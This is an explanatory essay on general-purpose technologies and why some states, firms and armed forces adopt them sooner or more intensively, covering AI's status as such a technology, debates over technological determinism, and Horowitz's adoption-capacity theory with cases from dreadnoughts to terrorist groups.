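# How Technology and Institutions Together Decide Which Actors Reach General-Purpose Technologies

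## What a general-purpose technology is and what it means to reach one

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list, adapted from Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, that runs from the domestication of plants around 9000 BCE to the internet. Economists study these technologies for their effect on long-run growth, and scholars of international politics study them because economic leadership has tended to pass to countries that used them well.

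Many actors (states, armed forces, firms and other organisations) usually know about a general-purpose technology soon after it appears, but far fewer have it early, and fewer still benefit from it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) followed 25 major technologies of the last two centuries through 139 countries and estimated that a technology took 42 years on average to reach a country. After that, non-Western countries used it about half as intensively as Western ones.

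Even an actor that buys the technology may get little from it. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, describes a study by David Dranove and his co-authors of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Large hospitals, and hospitals in cities with many health-IT workers, were the most likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit after six years. They lacked help with co-invention, the changes to products, work and organisation that a user must make before it can benefit from a technology.

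### The three criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named general-purpose technologies in the 1990s and set out three criteria for them. The technology has room to improve, so that it gets better and cheaper for its users; it spreads to most sectors; and it makes new products and processes easier to invent in the sectors that use it. Together these criteria form a loop, which Agrawal and colleagues say distinguishes general-purpose technologies from other useful ones. An advance in the core technology makes research in the industries that use it more productive, and the results give the technology's makers reason to improve it again. This loop works against the diminishing returns that innovation would normally face.

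Electricity meets all three criteria. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, tracked the share of horsepower that electric motors supplied in 15 American manufacturing sectors. The motors spread through all of them, fastest between 1899 and 1919, and the sectors' ranking by that share barely changed. Electricity also became cheaper, although the price of computing has since fallen at least a hundred times faster. Reliable current made further inventions possible, including producing hydrogen by electrolysis, melting scrap steel in arc furnaces and fabricating semiconductor chips. It also eventually led engineers to redesign factory layouts around individual motors.

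The light bulb is a much weaker example of a general-purpose technology, even though nearly all work needs light. Baily and colleagues use it to distinguish a rise in the level of productivity from a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose better lighting makes every worker 4 per cent more productive and takes 20 years to reach every workplace. Output per hour grows about 0.2 percentage points a year faster for those 20 years. Growth then returns to its old rate, although the 4 per cent gain remains. A technology that keeps improving and prompting inventions produces new gains before the earlier ones have finished spreading. The bulb did prompt some further development, and Baily and colleagues concede in a footnote that demand for electric lighting led to central power stations.

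Wide use alone is therefore a poor test of whether a technology is general-purpose. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) borrows another example from Lipsey and his co-authors, the screw, which almost every industry uses but always for the same job of fastening things together. An industry's size is no better a test. Cotton textiles were once the largest industry in several countries but had few applications outside their own field.

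No sharp line separates general-purpose technologies from others, because most technologies have each of the three properties to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau point out. Lists of general-purpose technologies therefore differ. Lipsey's includes the motor vehicle, while Ding classes the automobile, like cotton, as a big industry that falls short. Ding also doubts that room for improvement is essential, since a technology with endless uses could in principle need no improvement from the start. In practice, users' demands keep its makers improving it.

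### Whether AI qualifies

The case that AI is a general-purpose technology usually concerns generative AI, the systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) assess it against each criterion. As evidence of improvement, they cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. As evidence of further inventions, they point to the chat interface and to agents that edit and test software without a programmer typing each line. How widely AI is used is harder to judge. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using AI of any kind in March 2026, whereas the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent the previous November. Most of that gap probably comes from McKinsey's sample, which leans heavily towards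 large corporations. Baily, Byrne and colleagues describe the evidence that generative AI already is a general-purpose technology as suggestive, and the evidence that it could be one as strong. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reaches much the same view.

Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, observes that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that wider use will need inventions nobody has yet made. If profitable use were still concentrated years from now in firms that were digital from the start, AI would fail the breadth criterion for a general-purpose technology, however good the models had become. It would fail the improvement criterion if test scores kept rising while the cost of getting real work done stayed the same. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open the possibility that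 AI extends the computer revolution rather than being a separate technology. In that case, Baily and colleagues suggest, the gains from generative AI might only replace the fading gains from earlier computing, and productivity would keep growing at its recent rate.

### Building, copying and using

A country can "have" a technology in three senses. It may build the most advanced version. It may produce the technology later, by imitation or under licence. Or many of its people may use it across many trades, wherever the equipment came from.

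Different countries led in inventing, manufacturing and widely using the petrol-driven car. Karl Benz patented his in Germany in 1886. French firms then began making cars, at first with engines built under licence from Daimler, and by 1900 France had a larger motor industry than Germany. Cars first came into wide use in the United States, which had most of the world's cars by the 1920s.

With electricity, the gap between building a technology and using it can be measured. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and no country was clearly ahead in 1885. According to the figures Ding cites, the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as second-placed Germany by 1900, and more than twice Germany's capacity to generate alternating current by 1913. These are national totals, but the United States had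 only about a third more people than Germany in 1900, so population can't explain much of the tenfold lead in tramways.

### The adoption curve

Plot the share of possible users who have a technology against time and the result usually looks like a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle, a flat top. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve,

$$F(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-b(t-t_0)}}$$

where *F* is the share at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which adoption stops, *b* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half its ceiling. One way to arrive at this formula is to suppose that people take up a technology after meeting someone who already has it. Early on there are few users to learn from, and late on there are few people left to persuade, so the growth comes in between.

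Differences in the cost of adoption can produce nearly the same curve. If everyone knows about the technology from the start but adoption costs vary, with most users near the average, then a falling price brings in a few users first, then most of them, then the stragglers. Agrawal and colleagues report evidence consistent with this for business computing, where firms with more resources, and firms in cities with more expertise, found co-invention easier and moved first. The shape of the curve alone can't show which explanation is right. The distinction matters for policy because publicity speeds adoption only if people are held back by not knowing about the technology.

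American industry reached electricity in 1882, 1894 or 1929, depending on the definition. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 per cent of horsepower in the median manufacturing sector, and end it around 1929, when the adoption curve flattened. By the same 1 per cent rule, they start the information-technology era in 1971, two decades after large computers entered service. Adoption was still climbing when their data stopped in 2003.

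The date a country first uses a technology and how intensively it uses it can also vary separately. Comin and Mestieri take one common curve for each technology and let it shift in two directions for each country. A sideways shift means the technology came earlier or later, and a vertical shift means the country uses more or less of it than its income would suggest. Across countries and technologies, they find that delays near the top of the range are ten times as long as those near the bottom, and that intensity differs eightfold.

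Over two centuries, the delay before new technologies reached poor countries shrank relative to rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they used them grew. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. In a growth model, these two trends reproduce about three-quarters of that widening, with delay accounting for much of it in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth. The result depends on the model, particularly on how it removes the effect of income on demand, though the findings reportedly hold when that assumption is relaxed.

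AI use already has the same split. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent did so every day.

### Institutions and absorptive capacity

Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Most attempts to explain it focus on institutions, absorptive capacity, or both.

An institution is a lasting rule or organisation, such as a tax system, navy, school system or regulator, that shapes what an actor can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses a similarly broad definition in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (2025). He includes the economic arrangements that shape incentives and opportunities, such as property rights, contract law and public education, and the political arrangements that distribute power and limit its use. He also includes how officials interpret and enforce laws,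 so two countries with identical patent statutes may have different institutions if the courts in one of them take bribes.

Absorptive capacity is an actor's ability to recognise, learn and apply knowledge that comes from outside. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the term its standard meaning in a 1990 article about firms. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what a firm already knows. Doing its own research gives a company inventions, and also people who can read a rival's work and see what is worth copying. Without that research, a company may not know what to copy, let alone how. Copying is therefore cheaper than inventing but still takes substantial investment, and an actor that does not work with a technology in its early years may find it harder to catch up later.

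Institutions and absorptive capacity overlap but are not the same. A school system is an institution, and what its graduates can understand is part of a country's absorptive capacity. The hospitals Dranove studied show why the difference matters, because much of the capacity they needed was in the local labour market rather than in the hospitals themselves.

### Four answers

Scholars have offered four main answers to the question of who reaches a general-purpose technology and who gains from it.

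- **Technology and competition.** Military and economic rivalry pushes societies towards whatever technologies give an advantage, a claim that the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism and that belongs to the wider family of technological determinism.
- **Money and organisation.** An armed force takes up an innovation if it can pay for it and can reorganise itself to use it, which Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, calls adoption capacity.
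- **Early dominance of new industries.** The country that corners innovation in a leading sector, meaning a new and fast-growing industry, collects monopoly profits before others can imitate it and so becomes the economic leader.
- **Wide diffusion.** The country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most parts of its economy pulls ahead over several decades, and Ding, who makes this case, thinks that it depends on training ordinary engineers in large numbers.

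Ding compares the last two, which are direct rivals. His claim covers only great powers already near the technological frontier, where firms can quickly copy or license one another's inventions and being first is worth less. The first two are more useful for explaining whether an actor adopts a technology at all. Horowitz developed his for armed forces, so applying it to firms or whole economies needs further justification.

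## The view that technology and competition decide

Scholars mostly use the phrase "technological determinism" to criticise one another. Dafoe, who defends a version of the idea, began his doctorate at Cornell in a department that studied technology by closely observing the people involved. He recalled in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the department treated determinism as a straw man that no serious scholar held. His 2015 typology separates several claims that the phrase conflates.

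The most familiar version of this view concerns the order of invention. Some technologies have to come before others. It is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power, for example. Dafoe's example from AI is that researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. People can accept that inventions come in a rough order and still think that societies decide what to do with each one.

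A separate claim is that technology reshapes society profoundly, as when farming and then industry changed how most people lived. The mildest version is that people build their politics into things, as in Paris, which has long straight boulevards partly because they made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. The political theorist Langdon Winner instead stressed unintended consequences. He argued that societies adopt one technology after another without knowing what each will do to them, so the result follows neither a fixed path nor anyone's plan.

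The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, described "technological momentum". People could have built a system in several ways, but once they have invested money and training in one, changing course becomes expensive. American cities, for example, spread out around the car and would now be hard to refit for walking. Momentum fits awkwardly among determinist views because it makes early choices matter more. Dafoe suspects that scholars often exaggerate momentum, and that even heavy early investment in electric cars would probably not have kept petrol cars from becoming dominant.

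The order of invention limits how early anyone can build a technology, and momentum affects how easily an actor can switch to it. The claims about social effects mostly concern what happens afterwards. None of this explains why an actor that dislikes a technology would adopt it anyway.

### How competition pushes actors to adopt

Dafoe's explanation is military-economic adaptationism. Suppose several states know about a new weapon or production method, and one of them adopts it. If it works, that state wins more battles or produces more with the same labour. It can then take land, customers or capital from the others, which must copy the technology or lose those resources. After enough rounds of competition, most of the surviving states use the technology, including some that never wanted it. Critics of determinism have long argued that technology only makes new actions possible. Dafoe agrees,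 and adds that competition forces people to take them.

Much of this selection happens without anyone being defeated. Wars are rare in any given year, but a government that sees a neighbour's new guns can respond before it loses to them. This is called vicarious selection, because people act on what they expect competition to do to them. Dafoe compares it to a wind tunnel, where engineers can reject a bad wing without crashing an aircraft.

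Anticipation makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. A state that copies its neighbour out of fear looks much like one that copies for prestige, and Dafoe accepts that imitation and status make most historical cases hard to interpret. A critic can also attribute the decision to an ideology of military greatness. Dafoe therefore relies on Tokugawa Japan, which turned away from firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853.

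Dafoe also uses an example from Hughes. Britain long kept small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its taste for local government, and moved to a national grid only when war made their cost too high. In the interview, Dafoe dated that pressure to the Second World War, but it came with the First, and Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926. The correction doesn't change the point that Britain kept an arrangement it liked for as long as it could afford to.

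How long an actor can hold out depends on its starting position and on the size of the advantage it is refusing. In the simplest case, a state that refuses a technology begins *R* times as rich as a rival that adopts it, and the rival's economy then grows faster by *s* a year. The rival draws level after

$$T=\frac{\ln R}{s}$$

years. If the refuser starts out ten times as rich and the rival gains two percentage points a year, that takes about 115 years. If the rival gains ten points a year, it takes 23. A weapon can shorten the wait drastically, because a battle may settle in a day what growth rates would settle in a century. Geography can lengthen it.

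Competition is also stronger in some places than in others. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. The theory therefore predicts strong pressure on exposed actors facing a large advantage, and much less on rich or sheltered ones.

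### The argument that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a far stronger position in *The future of AI is already written*. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever it chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

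Proponents of this view argue that each invention requires certain earlier ones, and that people don't choose which. Once those exist, the new invention follows quickly. As evidence, they cite repeated cases of separate inventors arriving at the same invention at the same time, and of isolated societies developing similar technologies. They say people can delay or ban a technology for a while, but not permanently if it has no close substitute and offers quick, overwhelming advantages.

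Barnett and colleagues then put AI that replaces workers into that class. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that the choice between tools that help workers and systems that replace them is false, and that people can only decide whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They also argue that full automation is desirable, but that claim doesn't depend on whether it is inevitable.

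### What simultaneous invention shows

The evidence of simultaneous invention is good, though limited. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) draws on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled 1,546 cases and found that the number of inventors per case followed the pattern that chance would produce. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

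Chance, however, leaves some inventions unmade. If many people search independently and each possible invention has an average of *μ* successful inventors, the probability that exactly *k* people make it is roughly

$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^{k}e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

If possible inventions have an average of one inventor each, 37 per cent have none, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have several. Historians would then find multiple inventors behind about two-fifths of the inventions they knew of, even though more than a third of possible inventions had never been made. If the average is five, fewer than 1 per cent go unmade. A catalogue of multiple inventions can't show that invention is inevitable in general, but it does suggest that invention becomes close to certain when many capable people are looking for the same thing. That describes AI today better than most of history.

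The inventors in these examples also worked in a small group of countries. Hall, Héroult, Whittle and von Ohain all had access to advanced industry and scientific training that most of the world lacked. The prerequisites that Barnett and colleagues describe had fallen into place in only a few countries.

Even a near-tie can leave one actor with the technology and the other without it. On the same day in February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones. The office recorded Bell's filing fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, and Bell received the patent. Somebody was going to patent a telephone in the 1870s, but which company controlled the American business for the life of the patent depended on the order of two filings made on the same day.

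Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to large language models. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe also thinks breakthroughs have a window, which opens when computing becomes cheap enough to use an idea and closes when computing is so cheap that any doctoral student could stumble on the idea. This helps forecast when a technology will first be built, but not who will build it, and one model that arrived two years into its window is weak evidence of how long such windows usually last.

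### Whether isolated societies converge

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues think such parallels show that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They list the wheel and writing among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently.

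Both are awkward examples. In *Technocalvinism*, the fullest published reply to the essay, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and had no carts to run on them. A common explanation is that Mexico had no animals fit to pull a cart, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used their llamas to carry loads rather than pull carts. He doesn't show that carts would have been worth using in that terrain. Still, the Aztec case is a problem for the view that people soon put an available technology to use.

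The Incas needed to keep records, as empires usually do, and did so with knotted cords called khipus, without paper or script. The anthropology magazine Sapiens describes khipus as combining numbers and language in a three-dimensional form, and scholars still struggle to read the narrative ones.

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas collects more cases of this kind. The people of Cahokia, in North America, built a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. Pacific navigators used stick charts to record how to cross the ocean. Neolithic Britons living near subsistence built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids of Giza. Before European diseases arrived, central Amazonia had wooden towns and roads up to nearly 150 feet wide, and its people had cultivated an area of forest at least the size of France.

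Maas mainly addresses the reply that such societies don't count because they were not really technological. If a civilisation is defined as a society with writing, cities and stone monuments, then it is trivially true that all civilisations converged on them. The surviving evidence also over-represents societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushans, near modern Peshawar, built wooden towers at least 400 feet high, which eventually burned to nothing after lightning strikes.

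These cases count heavily against the idea of a single efficient solution, but less against Dafoe's view. The Incas and Aztecs developed independently of Europe until the Spanish crossed the ocean. The conquest is poor evidence for the merits of any one Spanish technology, since disease and local allies contributed much to the Spanish victory. But it fits a theory in which societies have more freedom when strong rivals can't reach them. Maas warns that judging societies by whether they survived competition introduces survivorship bias, and he notes that settled states sometimes lost to peoples who lacked their technology.

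The economist Matt Clancy asks whether the same technologies would emerge if history ran again from the beginning, a question the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked about evolution. Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable* summarises his answer as a middle position, in which another history would produce similar broad kinds of technology but the timing, sequence and details of inventions would differ. That seems about right on this evidence, but it is of little help in forecasting who gets AI first, which depends on timing and sequence. Movable type, for example, appeared in China centuries before Gutenberg but transformed Europe first, partly because a printer needed far fewer pieces of type for the Latin alphabet than for thousands of characters.

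### Whether bans can work

The most important part of the Mechanize argument is its account of why societies refuse some technologies. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they attribute this to the availability of coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and states built them despite efforts to stop proliferation. They argue that human cloning, which looks like an exception, is a weak test because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage and restraint has lasted only one generation.

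Their examples of failed bans are weaker than they look. Catholic monarchies censored and licensed the printing press and failed to hold back Protestantism, but they were trying to control what people printed rather than forgo the press. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers got the designs to the United States and other parts of Europe. But many other places could in principle have smuggled the same designs, and they built no industry with them. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s is the strongest example, since it collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

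Three failures also can't show how often restraint fails. Maas has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases in which societies delayed, held back or abandoned a technology. Many still need proper analysis, and some may involve technologies that weren't worth having, so the list doesn't give a success rate for restraint either.

Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute, so by the essay's reasoning societies had little choice but to use them. Governments and investors then spent years subsidising wind and solar power before either could compete, and both now compete on cost. Barnett and colleagues treat the available substitutes as given, but here people set out to create one. However, this took decades, and the countries involved kept burning coal in the meantime. The example shows that money can change which technology is competitive,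 but not that a state can safely refuse one that is already far ahead.

Drago also notices that the essay's claim narrows. The claim is at first that technologies appear almost by themselves once their prerequisites exist. In the later discussion of bans, it covers only technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. He calls the result unfalsifiable, because a supporter can always say that any technology societies declined was not decisive.

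He is right unless someone measures a technology's advantage separately from its adoption. A historian can compare the range of two guns, or the cost of two kinds of power, before looking at who adopted them. If states often declined the much better technology while exposed to rivals that had it, the theory would be wrong. Dafoe's version also needs a separate measurement, because it is just as easy to call whatever survived the fitter.

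The replies therefore seriously weaken the claim that technologies come in one order and one form. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that rivals will not leave a large and immediate advantage unused, and most of the argument about AI rests on that claim. Someone could also accept that automation will come but dispute who will own the machines, a question the essay largely leaves out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject technological determinism about AI.

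### From "someone" to a particular actor

Even if the narrower claim is true, it concerns humanity as a whole. Suppose 20 firms each have a 10 per cent chance of building some system within a decade, and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

Someone will very probably build a general-purpose technology, although any particular firm has only a small chance of doing so. Firms buy the same chips and read the same papers, so their chances of success are correlated. This correlation makes it somewhat less likely that at least one firm succeeds, but it does not change each firm's own chance. Nuclear weapons are the essay's example of a technology that the world could not forgo, and nine states have them.

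The same applies to dates. Prerequisites can show that a technology was impossible before a certain year, and competition gives a reason to expect it later, but neither shows when Brazil or a particular bank will have it. That date also depends on what "have" means. Barnett and colleagues write that any nation that does not adopt AI will fall far behind. This claim is about use, but their evidence of simultaneous discovery is about first invention. A country could avoid falling behind in their sense by using AI models it did not train.

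Drago thinks that two decisions brought advanced AI forward by decades, though nobody can check this. Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. He adds that few people can advance the most capable AI, and cites reports that Meta offered a single researcher more than a billion dollars. If skilled people are that scarce, an actor that wants the technology and has the money for it may still be unable to develop it.

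### The case for social constructivism

The department that Dafoe joined had good reasons for its scepticism. Writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Lewis Mumford, who wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul, who wrote of "la technique", had treated technology almost as a being with a will of its own. The next generation studied archives and workshops, found people arguing about what to build, and called their approach social constructivism.

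Their best-known case is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analysed in 1984. The pedals of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel went further with each turn. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride, though in hindsight it looks like a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle. Many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker concluded that these groups were in effect judging two different objects, one that worked very well and one that didn't work.

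Manufacturers tried many designs in response, including tricycles and machines with smaller wheels. The air-filled tyre began as a cure for vibration, which mattered to riders of low-wheeled bicycles. Racing cyclists did not think vibration was a problem and laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races. Racing cyclists then wanted it for speed, and the argument over the high wheel ended, an outcome Pinch and Bijker call closure.

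Under their method, a historian may not explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people settled what "better" meant during the dispute that needs explaining. This rule guards against the common mistake of treating the present design as the goal and everything else as a detour.

A determinist can argue from the same story that racers' tastes delayed the safety bicycle by a few years but the result was never in much doubt. A chain drive lets a small wheel go as far per turn of the pedals as a big one, and air-filled tyres are faster on rough roads, whatever anyone thinks of them. A constructivist can answer that speed decided the matter because racing had prestige, and that a society that cared mostly about carrying goods might have settled on something else. The case can't decide between them, because we can't observe how bicycles would have developed in the 1880s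 without racing.

It does show that small groups can influence a technology's form and timing even when some version of it was very likely. The dispute over whether AI companies should build tools for workers or replacements for them is about this kind of influence. Dafoe says constructivists worry that talk of inevitable AI leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. He himself worries that people who overestimate their freedom will waste effort on changes that competition is bound to undo.

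### Two scales of explanation

Dafoe thinks the two camps mostly study different things. Scholars who read letters and minutes tend to conclude that individuals and ideas made the difference, while those who study centuries of data on energy use, building heights or economic growth tend to see trends that no one directed. He illustrates this with an imaginary science of water, in which some scientists study wind and can show how it makes ripples, and others throw in rocks and measure the waves. A third, eccentric group reports that the sea rises and falls with the position of the moon all over the world, but can't explain why.

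The third group could be right even without a mechanism to explain its claim, but the first two groups would be right to ask for one. Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition drives the long-term trends in technology. A historian who studies a single decision will seldom see this mechanism at work, because its effects appear over much longer periods.

Scale is probably not the whole explanation. Military historians often work on a small scale, studying particular battles and commanders, yet Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that they can slip into determinism without saying so, especially when they write about military revolutions. People also steer some of the long trends. Dafoe cites the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but chip firms knew about that trend for decades and planned their investment to keep up with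 it.

The tides are a better comparison than Dafoe's account of them in the interview suggests. He says the water is highest when the moon is directly overhead, but in most real harbours high water comes hours earlier or later, and the tidal range varies from a few centimetres in some seas to more than 15 metres in Canada's Bay of Fundy. The moon's pull is nearly the same in all these places. The differences come from the depth of the water and the shape of the coast, so pilots need a separate tide table for each harbour.

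Competition also leaves part of the outcome unexplained. It gives two neighbouring states the same reason to copy a rival's gun, but one may do it in ten years while the other takes a century or never manages it. The second state may have seen the danger but lacked the money for the guns, or anyone who could cast them.

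## The view that money and organisation decide

Adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz (2010) set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, is about shortages of this kind. He argues that an armed force needs both money and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

The theory covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight. Horowitz calls the moment when an actor first makes an innovation's potential reasonably clear to everyone else its demonstration point. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt or counter the innovation, ally with or against the state that has it, or stay neutral.

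### Two kinds of demand

Financial intensity is the amount of money and other resources an actor must mobilise to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, and Horowitz treats it as lower when civilians use the same technology. An army that buys lorries shares the cost of the factories with civilian customers, but a navy can't do the same for aircraft carriers because civilians don't buy them.

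Organisational capital is harder to pin down. Horowitz takes the idea from business research, where it roughly means whatever is left of a firm's stock-market value after subtracting its physical assets. For armed forces he uses three indicators:

- **Experimentation.** He looks in budgets for money spent on trying out new methods.
- **Age.** He counts the years since the force lost a major war or its country changed regime, on the assumption that long-established organisations have more people with a stake in the old methods.
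- **Breadth of mission.** He reads internal documents to see whether a force defines itself by a goal or by one way of reaching it. The US Army in Vietnam, for example, was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it found counter-insurgency hard to take up.

Suppose an innovation demands *M* in money and *C* in organisational capital, and actor *i* has *m*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ. Adoption succeeds only if

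$$m_i \ge M \quad\text{and}\quad c_i \ge C$$

Extra money does little in the short run for a force that fails the second condition. Nobody can observe *C* directly, so Horowitz infers it from the first adopter's organisation. This inference is weak because the first adopter may have been more flexible than the innovation required.

An innovation spreads more slowly when it demands more money or more organisational change. High cost favours states that are already rich, but a need for major reorganisation can work against them because large, successful forces tend to be bureaucratic. The need to reorganise also gives the first adopter a longer lead. Combining the two demands gives four sets of predictions.

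| Money | Organisational change | Likely adopters | Spread | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A few rich and flexible forces | Slowest, with a long lead for the first adopter | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Rich states, even rigid ones | Slow, but faster if the cost falls | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Flexible actors, including small and poor ones | Uneven, with established actors late | Suicide bombing |
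| Low | Low | Almost any actor that wants it | Fastest, with a short lead | None |

His remaining case, the all-big-gun battleship, falls in the middle on both.

### Battleships, carriers and nuclear weapons

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. Earlier battleships carried a mix of heavy and medium guns, while *Dreadnought* carried ten of the heaviest type and could fight at longer range. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* reports that the new battleships spread much as the theory predicts. The ship made Britain's existing fleet obsolete. This helped Germany, which had been behind but had fewer old ships to replace, narrow the gap.

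Brazil shows what a navy could and could not get with money alone. It could not build a dreadnought, but in 1910 it took delivery of two from British yards, before France, Italy or Russia had one in service. They were among the most powerful warships in the world. That November their crews mutinied against flogging, and the government afterwards disabled the ships' guns, so for a time Brazil could not use them.

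Horowitz distinguishes aircraft carriers from carrier warfare, the practice of fighting with them. Several navies acquired carriers after the Second World War, but few came close to the American system of large air groups working with escorts. Most states instead countered carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. This fits his prediction for an innovation that is expensive and hard to organise, but the fit depends on a strict standard for successful adoption. The Yale Review of International Studies objects that Horowitz seems to count only the United States as a full adopter, although France's *Charles de Gaulle* also launches aircraft by catapult. By a looser standard, carrier warfare would have spread further and the theory would have less to explain.

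Nuclear weapons cost a great deal, but even a few crude ones give a state enormous power, and a state can acquire them without rebuilding its armed forces. Horowitz argues that the cost has kept most states from acquiring them, and that many states that could build them have chosen to rely on American protection instead. He also expects the barrier to fall as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience.

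North Korea is an awkward case for this view because it built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies. It could do so partly because the weapons had become easier to build, and probably also because the government badly wanted them. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, states usually spend between 1 and 10 per cent of national income on their armed forces, so a government can multiply its military budget several times without the country becoming any richer. The money available for an innovation therefore depends partly on the threat a state perceives, which means that competition also matters. Horowitz accepts that capacity is necessary but not sufficient, and he treats threats and domestic politics as separate influences.

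### Suicide bombing and the dispute over age

There are enough terrorist groups for a statistical test. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* cites an estimate that the materials for a suicide bomb cost about $150, so almost any group can afford one. The organisational demands are much heavier, because a group has to recruit people prepared to kill themselves and loses members with each attack. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, a group whose theology it rejected.

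Horowitz began with 823 groups recorded between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. In his simplest model, the probability that a group used suicide bombing depends only on its age *a*, in years:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.407+0.066a}}$$

This gives 32 per cent for a group aged five and 6 per cent for one aged 35. Age still mattered when he allowed for groups' motives, their region and their links to al-Qaeda. Nationalist motives made no significant difference, which counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's view that foreign occupation drives the tactic.

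Age mattered mostly among religious groups. Their estimated probability of adoption was between 50 and 60 per cent in the first five years, 27 per cent by year 15 and 15 per cent by year 22. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and age had no significant effect. Horowitz suggests that religious networks passed on the necessary know-how, so a group's flexibility mattered most when it had someone to learn from. But 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic, and he cannot tell whether other religious networks would have worked the same way.

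The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory once the problems in the research design are corrected. Their most damaging criticism is that Horowitz calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year therefore counts as 23 years old.

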